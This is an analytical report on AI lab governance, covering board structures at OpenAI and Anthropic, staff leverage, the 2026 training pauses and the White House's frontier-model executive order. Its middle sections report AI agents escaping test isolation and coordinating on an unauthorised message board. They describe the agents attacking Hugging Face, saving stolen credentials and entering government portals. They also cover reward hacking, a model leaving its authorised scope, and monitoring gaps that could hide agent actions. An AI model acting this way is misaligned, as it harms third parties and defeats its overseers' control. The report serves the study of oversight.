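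OpenAI later planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, as Fortune's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard* (2025) reports. The following month OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge. Taylor attributed the reversal to discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. They could have gone to court to block the plan, so their opposition probably mattered more than the former employees'.

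OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The foundation owns about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation alone appoints and removes the business's directors.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he may attend the board's meetings and see all the safety information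 its directors receive.

The two states also set conditions on how OpenAI governs itself. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts limits on its own powers. Its directors must report to them twice a year, and the company's senior managers must do so every quarter, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains. If OpenAI breaks the conditions, the attorneys general can go to court. OpenAI could have quietly weakened the safety committee before the restructuring, but it would now have to explain itself to the attorneys general.

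The main weakness is the overlap between the two boards. In May 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The foundation's directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Musk's lawyer asked Altman, who has senior roles in both organisations, whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The foundation's other seven directors could still outvote him.

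Halting a release may be easier for a board than firing a chief executive. A halt affects one product for a limited time, and the staff can keep their jobs and their leader while the committee waits for answers. An executive who defied the committee would also risk a dispute with two attorneys general. The old board could question Altman or dismiss him, but it had no option in between that it trusted to work.

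### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this legal form was not enough. That form lets directors consider the public interest without making them answer to anyone who represents it, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. So Anthropic gave a separate body, the Trust, a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority of the board.

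The design provides for five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company. The trustees advise the board and the executives but do not manage the company. They could dismiss its chief executive only through the directors they elect, once those directors held a majority on the board.

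*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change these arrangements. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors can also agree on one, until the Trust gains the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the third route could make the Trust a weak check. If investors can abolish the trustees' powers, the trustees may avoid provoking them. The essay also objects that public information leaves important details about the Trust unclear, and that the right to enforce the Trust's terms belongs to the company and certain large stockholders, the parties most likely to benefit if the trustees do nothing.

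The argument for the stockholders' power is that somebody has to be able to correct the trustees. Five people with no money at stake could make a serious mistake, and nobody had tried this arrangement before. The Harvard article calls the power a failsafe and notes that the required supermajority grows as the company's technology becomes more powerful. A supermajority is also hard to assemble when founders, employees and outside investors all hold shares and want different things.

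Each side is right about some disputes. The Trust probably works well for gradual influence, such as choosing directors who take safety seriously. In a sudden conflict that threatened the company's value, investors would have the strongest reason to unite against the Trust. The trustees would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board, because no shareholding can stop staff from leaving. Their best protection may be to explain their reasons early to the people whose cooperation they would need.

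### Founders and parent companies

Meta's board has much less power over Mark Zuckerberg than either of these boards has over its chief executive. His shares carry ten votes each, so he holds a majority of the votes while owning only a small part of the company, and he can elect the directors who are supposed to supervise him. If Meta's leadership team decided against releasing a model and Zuckerberg disagreed, nobody inside the company could overrule him. Regulators, courts and his own staff could still create difficulties for him if he went ahead.

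Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's directors depend on the votes of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Pichai can stop a release that Hassabis wants, but he can also insist on one that Hassabis would rather delay, and he has a search business to protect. A parent company can therefore overrule a lab's chief executive, but not necessarily in favour of safety.

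### What staff letters and resignations achieved

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not said how much the team would get each year, so it could postpone most of the computing power without openly breaking its promise.

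Leike resigned that month and said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Sutskever left at about the same time, but testified that he had a new research idea better suited to a new company, so counting every departure as a protest would overstate the dissent. OpenAI broke up Leike's team within days and moved its members to other groups. Later that year it also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that she chose to leave because she saw no other job at OpenAI where she could continue the work.

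The resignations may have prompted OpenAI to create the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. OpenAI announced the committee eleven days after Leike explained his departure. Altman was an original member but left in September 2024, when Kolter became chair. OpenAI may have been planning the committee already, but the bad publicity gave the company a reason to hurry.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter did not give anyone the power to stop a model, but it drew attention to the agreements that kept former staff quiet. OpenAI had already begun releasing people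 from these agreements.

Google's staff had one clear success in 2018, when they got the company to abandon a Pentagon program that would have used its AI in drone operations. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 employees, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai about military uses of Google's AI. Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". Fortune noted that AI companies had become much keener on government business since 2018. Google therefore gives up more by refusing a contract than it did then, so the same letter puts less pressure on the company.

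In July 2026 lab staff called for restraint across the industry in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which companies also endorsed. The endorsements made the letter harder to dismiss as the view of a few dissidents. They also make its influence difficult to measure, because executives may have already agreed with it. A company also gives up little by supporting a general slowdown as long as its rivals have not agreed to one.

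Individual employees continued to resign in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. The economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month and criticised its advertising plans in The New York Times. One researcher's departure rarely stops a lab from acting, and it can weaken internal opposition because the people who object most strongly are often the first to leave.

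### Where leverage comes from

Staff with scarce skills have leverage only if many of them act together and can use those skills elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI could have replaced a few researchers, but not 750 people in a week. Murati told Nadella it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Several rich companies wanted to hire the same people, so the threat to leave was credible.

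Equity helped unite the staff in 2023, because their shares would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. Owning shares also discourages employees from demanding a pause, which could lower the company's value or delay a sale. Former employees who still own shares have a similar conflict of interest, and the deposition transcript shows Sutskever was one of them. Staff without shares can speak more freely but have less influence over a company's investors.

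A public resignation works mainly by informing people who have power of their own. Leike's criticism could not force OpenAI to provide more computing power, but journalists, officials and board members could all read it. A resignation has more effect when it reveals a specific broken promise, as his did, than when it expresses general alarm, because outsiders can ask the company why it broke the promise.

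Control of computing power lets a few executives do what would otherwise take hundreds of employees. Sutskever told the court that the difference between AI with and without large funding was like the difference between "an ant and a cat". Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff because it already had the computers they needed. It also had approval rights over OpenAI's major transactions, although a Microsoft executive testified that it had never refused one, according to GeekWire. OpenAI has since won the right to offer its products through any cloud provider, so Microsoft would find it harder to play the same role again. Inside a lab, whoever allocates computing power can leave a safety team with too little to do its work, without dismissing anyone.

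In November 2023, these sources of leverage all supported the same demand. The staff wanted one thing that the board could grant in a day, and everyone would know at once whether it had. Investors and Microsoft also wanted the company intact. A call for restraint has none of these advantages. Staff have to agree on what to slow down and for how long, keep checking that the lab is doing it, and accept that their shares may lose value. If they quit instead, the employers with enough computing power to use their skills are mostly the lab's competitors.

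## How did labs decide to pause training and shelve models in 2026?

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026, and it held back a new model it had planned to release. Both pauses came after its AI agents got onto the internet from systems meant to contain them. Anthropic and Meta also stopped or delayed some of their work. OpenAI has published a lot about what its agents did and how it repaired its systems, but very little about who argued for pausing or resuming training.

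### The warnings before the July attack

In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from outside systems. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's network. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

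OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to see the problem, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software.
- By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. At around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
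- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cyber test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the server failed under the agents' activity. Responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.
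- On 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or what it meant. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. This kind of failure fits the organisational-process model. The responders had a routine for a compromised server, so they repaired the server and put it back into service, but nobody seems to have had the job of asking why the agents kept attacking it.

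OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack on Hugging Face largely by chance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these, they learned that it had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) reconstructs these events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

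OpenAI had already paused staff access to an internal model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, according to its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The company restored access for some staff after adding new tests and monitoring. However, that trial was small and staff were watching the model, while the cyber tests ran large numbers of agents with little supervision.

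### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

| Step | What OpenAI knew | How the public found out | Stated condition for going ahead | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of the cyber test and the research model, 19–25 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July | Review of each type of work under tighter controls | Customer products |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The July incident | OpenAI announced it on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Customer products and some research |
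| Hold on the largest planned training run, until 28 August | The July incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI announced the hold on 18 August and the restart on 1 September | More evidence of alignment, and new security requirements | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Pause in frontier training and internal use, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and the restart on 23 October | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Apparently, customers' use of released models |
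| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The Wall Street Journal reported it on 28 September | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Unclear |

OpenAI's August announcement came after the two-week pause had ended. It described the pause in the past tense, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the start to July. Outsiders therefore had no chance to comment on the pause's length or scope. The White House heard earlier about a related decision, the plan to delay Astra's release. An official told Axios on 7 August that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of that plan.

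OpenAI's pause was real but limited. Much of the work on Astra stayed on hold after the two weeks until staff could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout. One explanation for this exemption is that products bring in money. OpenAI's explanation is that the products had protections that the July tests lacked. When OpenAI ran its standard review system on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both explanations are probably true, and the exemption is consistent with either.

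OpenAI's decision to restart its largest run is harder to assess. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment first. It restarted the run ten days later, and on 1 September it said that new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported that in a simulation based on the July incident, with no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but the run was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently after more training. OpenAI did not say what result would have kept the run on hold.

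### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI agent in training limited internet access, and the agent contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around the day of the error. The public learned of the error and the pause five days later, a few hours after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Because of this timing, some news coverage linked the pause to the government websites.

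OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own training systems. After July it had closed many connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. So the repairs made before the August restart had left serious gaps. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and cut frontier training off from the live internet entirely. Agents that need to practise browsing now use stored copies of web pages.

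OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The company said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether the tests had found a harder one. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

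OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident in its safeguards, and it alone judged whether it had met that condition. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a similar condition for the ban on internet access, which will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be. It published its proposal for safety cases on 28 September, during the pause, and restarted training three days later, while still working on the framework for them.

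OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had argued that the first Astra was its best-aligned model so far because it did stay within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was "holding back" GPT-6.1 Astra, a milder phrase than "shelving" because it suggests the model could still be released.

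This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses. A pause after a security breach protects the company from another embarrassing breach, but in this case OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results. Still, it had released the first Astra less than a month earlier, so it had a new model to sell while it worked on the next.

### Anthropic and Meta

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The pause covered the kind of work in which the breaches had happened, much as OpenAI's first response did in July.

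Anthropic paused six months after removing its general promise to pause from its safety policy, which suggests that a lab can stop without such a promise, at least for a few weeks and after a public failure. Both companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. But OpenAI's two training pauses, and apparently Anthropic's, came after models had done something nobody had authorised, so an outsider who read only the thresholds would have had trouble predicting the pauses.

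In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Making that argument gave him an interest in showing that Meta can restrain itself, so his statement is good evidence of the delay but weaker evidence of the reason for it.

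### The delay over the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and testified about it in October.

The delay had two parts with different causes. From June to August, OpenAI did not know what had happened. It had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor all other work in which models used tools. Better internal reporting could not have helped until someone noticed the access. OpenAI probably found the access because it was searching old records after the Hugging Face attack.

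Somebody at OpenAI knew about the entry into the Australian government's portal in August, but the government did not know until 10 September. The gap was between 10 and 40 days, depending on the day of the discovery. OpenAI can move faster, since it contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found signs of a connection. But Hugging Face was already dealing with an attack, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel stolen passwords. The portal entry was two months old and would have seemed less urgent inside the company, though it might have seemed urgent to the portal's owners.

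A delay of a few weeks can have innocent reasons. Staff have to establish whether an agent got in and what it saw, and a false alarm to a government is embarrassing. OpenAI also had many cases to examine, and by late October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. It was similarly slow to tell the US government, waiting until September to report incidents from the summer.

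OpenAI's technical report suggests a further cause. It lists clarifying who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or notify the people affected as a task still to be done in late August. So when staff discovered the Medicare access that month, the company had not clearly settled who should tell the victims of such incidents. That would explain a delay even if nobody tried to hide anything. To rule out concealment, an investigator would need to know when a senior manager learned of the finding and what that manager did next.

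### Normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals, called O-rings, did not work properly in the cold. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to see damage that had once alarmed them as normal.

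Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Schedule pressure mattered because it shaped what everyone considered a reasonable risk. Information also got lost as it passed between offices, which she called structural secrecy. She warned against hindsight, because signals that look obvious after a disaster often seemed weak, mixed or routine to the people who received them.

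OpenAI normalised deviance only if staff recognised that the agents were breaking the rules, judged this acceptable, and then used that judgment to justify accepting the next violation. Evidence of missed warnings alone would not be enough to show this.

The advice of 27 June fits the first two parts. Responders saw agents using a server in a way nobody had intended, and the staff on call let the test continue. Someone who sees agents cheat every day could easily mistake an attack on a server for routine cheating. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by some means other than doing the task, and OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem found in every current frontier model.

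The third part is missing. OpenAI has not shown that anyone in July relied on the decision made in June. When responders found that someone had taken control of the server on 5 July, they treated it as a security incident, shut it down and made repairs. The repairs were inadequate, but people who had come to accept the behaviour would probably not have made any. The leaders who might have accepted the risk did not know about the message board. The whole sequence took about ten weeks, whereas NASA's involved several years of flights and formal reviews. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing signs and failing to act on them, which the evidence supports. Structural secrecy describes most of this better than normalisation does. The on-call staff's notes from June could change that assessment, particularly if they show that staff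 closed earlier alarms as expected behaviour.

In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and the engineers' own managers overruled them because the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. At OpenAI in June, the test also continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. A reform in August reversed this for critical alerts from OpenAI's monitoring system, so staff who want to continue now have to make the case. The alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

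The rule will work only if the teams follow it when a pause is expensive. Frequent false alarms would tempt them to dismiss alerts quickly, and that could become normal too. So far OpenAI seems to have become quicker to stop. It let a test continue in June after agents misused a server, but in September it paused all its frontier training after a single agent reached a chatbot.

### Who wanted to stop?

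OpenAI's published accounts don't name anyone who proposed or opposed a pause. The technical report refers to "on-call response staff" and to leaders. It says the repairs and the investigation went through the company's usual safety governance, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. This does not mean that either body asked for a pause. Sam Altman spoke publicly about the incidents, but chief executives often announce decisions that other people pushed for.

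OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Researchers whose projects stood idle may have wanted to restart sooner than the security staff who would have to explain another escape. This is only a guess based on their jobs, though, and many of OpenAI's researchers also worry about safety.

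The independent investigation could not fill the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but excludes the advice of 27 June, the repairs that preceded the restart on 7 July, and both training pauses. The investigators therefore had good access to the agents' behaviour but little reason to examine the main human decisions.

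Around the time training resumed in October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI alleged another breach of trust that the three had not mentioned. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right.

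None of the three researchers has said that they were fired for supporting a pause, so their dismissals are not evidence of which side they took in September. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who know who argued for the restart now have more reason to keep quiet, which makes it harder to find out what happened. In their open letter, the researchers warned that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

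## How did the White House arrive at its 2026 policy on frontier models?

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. Under this order, AI labs can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. Twelve days earlier, Trump had called off the signing of an almost identical order with a 90-day limit. The earlier draft leaked, so outsiders can compare the two texts and look for the reasons the limit changed.

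### The alarm over Mythos

Officials were circulating a first draft in February, according to Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, which summarises a Politico account. The draft dealt mainly with cybersecurity, including security standards for models, money for defences and a larger role for the NSA. Over the next few weeks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance received confidential briefings about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in computer systems. Anthropic began a gradual release in April but kept the model from the general public. One senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light" and said it prompted round-the-clock calls for days, the Wall Street Journal reported in September in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle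 to Sway Trump on AI*.

The administration was short of people to deal with the problem. It had cut the staff and funding of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks (Axios, *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led AI policy as the president's "AI and crypto czar", had left in March to co-chair an advisory council.

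Officials also disagreed in public. In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug", which would have meant government approval before release. Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down. Hassett then denied that anyone wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

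From late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, ran the talks with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. Officials asked company executives to sign confidentiality agreements. They also kept the final draft of the order out of the usual process, in which federal agencies comment before the president sees it. On 20 May, executives read a paper copy in two sessions next to the White House, and all seemed to agree with it. Trump was due to sign it the next day.

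### Who wanted what

Two senior White House officials and a person close to the administration described three camps to Politico. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that he had argued on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because the labs were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his under secretary Emil Michael wanted tighter controls, partly to keep China from getting the models. Wiles and Bessent wanted the labs to give the government a first look voluntarily. The Daily Beast quotes one official who thought Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", and another who described Cairncross as caught between industry and the hawks.

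Bessent and Cairncross both supported the order but fought over who should be in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The order gave Bessent much of what he wanted, putting the Treasury in charge of a "clearinghouse" for finding and repairing software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the Treasury's role to the danger to the financial sector and Bessent's contacts with the labs. It adds that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise got only consulting roles.

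The companies were divided too. OpenAI supported the outline of the order. Three people told Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*) that other industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. Fortune (2026) noted that AI regulation also splits Trump's base from the technology billionaires who helped bring him to office. Days before the planned signing, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory.

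### The cancelled signing

In the days before the ceremony, Cairncross, science adviser Michael Kratsios and staff secretary Will Scharf briefed Sacks on the order. Sacks told them he could accept it but pushed for a shorter window. He began to object on the night of Wednesday, 20 May, and called Trump the next morning. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included". The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start, when some executives were already on their way.

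*Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, gives Sacks's arguments and the drafters' replies. Sacks said reviews would slow the labs and the United States could lose its lead over China. Some officials had argued that without reviews China could turn the new models against the United States. Sacks also said the order might delay small updates. The drafters replied that labs would share a model for up to 90 days and that minor updates would not have to wait. He also feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory in practice, or that a future president would abuse it. The drafters pointed out that the order would not bind a future president.

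The last reply is weaker than it sounds, because a future president could ignore the order but would still inherit the tests, the staff and the labs' habit of taking part. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein supported the order, but conceded in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one. In June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, which disclaimed any licensing scheme, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that worked much like one. But Lutnick did not need the order to impose those controls, so Sacks's fear was a poor reason to reject it.

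Accounts conflict over who else persuaded Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post opened its report by crediting last-minute calls from industry leaders and Sacks, and named Musk and Zuckerberg among the leaders who warned Trump. Musk replied that Trump had called him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also disputed the timing, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

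The details in the Post's story fit the denials better than its opening does. One of its sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, but Trump had told reporters that morning that he had postponed the signing. If that source is right, the two men did not cause the cancellation. They may still have helped prevent a quick reversal, because the same source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward. Phone records would show when the calls took place, but not what was said.

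The evidence about Sacks is stronger. Politico had three sources for his intervention, and the Journal later reported that Wiles blamed his call. But the officials who drafted the order had a reason to emphasise his role, since it would be more embarrassing for them if Trump had simply disliked their work. A source who opposed the order told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and the two explanations could both be true. Four people also told Politico that the White House delayed the signing partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

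### The draft and the order side by side

Wiles led Bessent and Cairncross in working to revive the order, according to Wired's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed it on Monday, 1 June. Trump signed it in private the next day, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

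In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The table compares the draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before "other trusted partners" get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
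| Commerce Department's part in designing the system | Through the director of its standards institute, NIST | Through the commerce secretary and the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models the system covers | NSA director, after consulting others | Same |
| Labs' participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Text disclaims any power to create it | Same |
| Time to set up the tests and the system | 60 days | Same |

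The remaining differences are minor wording changes. Naming the commerce secretary may have been a gain for Lutnick, or it may only have made the text consistent, since it already listed the other agencies under their department heads.

This comparison casts doubt on part of the story about Sacks. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the 30-day window and a voluntary system limited to advanced models, and had pushed for the ban on licensing. But the draft that Trump refused to sign was already voluntary, applied only to advanced models and included the ban. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the spring, but the shorter window was the only clear concession to him between 21 May and 2 June.

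In both versions, the window comes before a lab shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Much of the press also got this wrong, describing the window as time before *public* release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model to themselves, so the public could wait far longer than 30 days. Axios' 20 May account of the draft, based on a summary, said labs would share models *at least* 90 days ahead, which made the order sound stricter than it was.

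Neither version of the order specifies what happens if testers find a model dangerous. Before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the drafters had postponed the question. The order therefore lets the government warn a lab but not stop a release.

### Why 30 days?

The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. This explains the policy as the choice of a single actor pursuing a set of goals. A government with these goals has to weigh what testers would find with more time against the drawbacks of delay.

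Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers find half of the remaining dangerous flaws every 15 days. They will find about 48% of the flaws in 14 days, 75% in 30 days and 98% in 90 days. If each percentage point adds 1 to the net value and each day of delay subtracts 0.2, the net values are 45 for 14 days, 69 for 30 and 80 for 90, so the government should choose 90 days. If each day of delay subtracts 0.5, the values are 41, 60 and 53, and it should choose 30 days.

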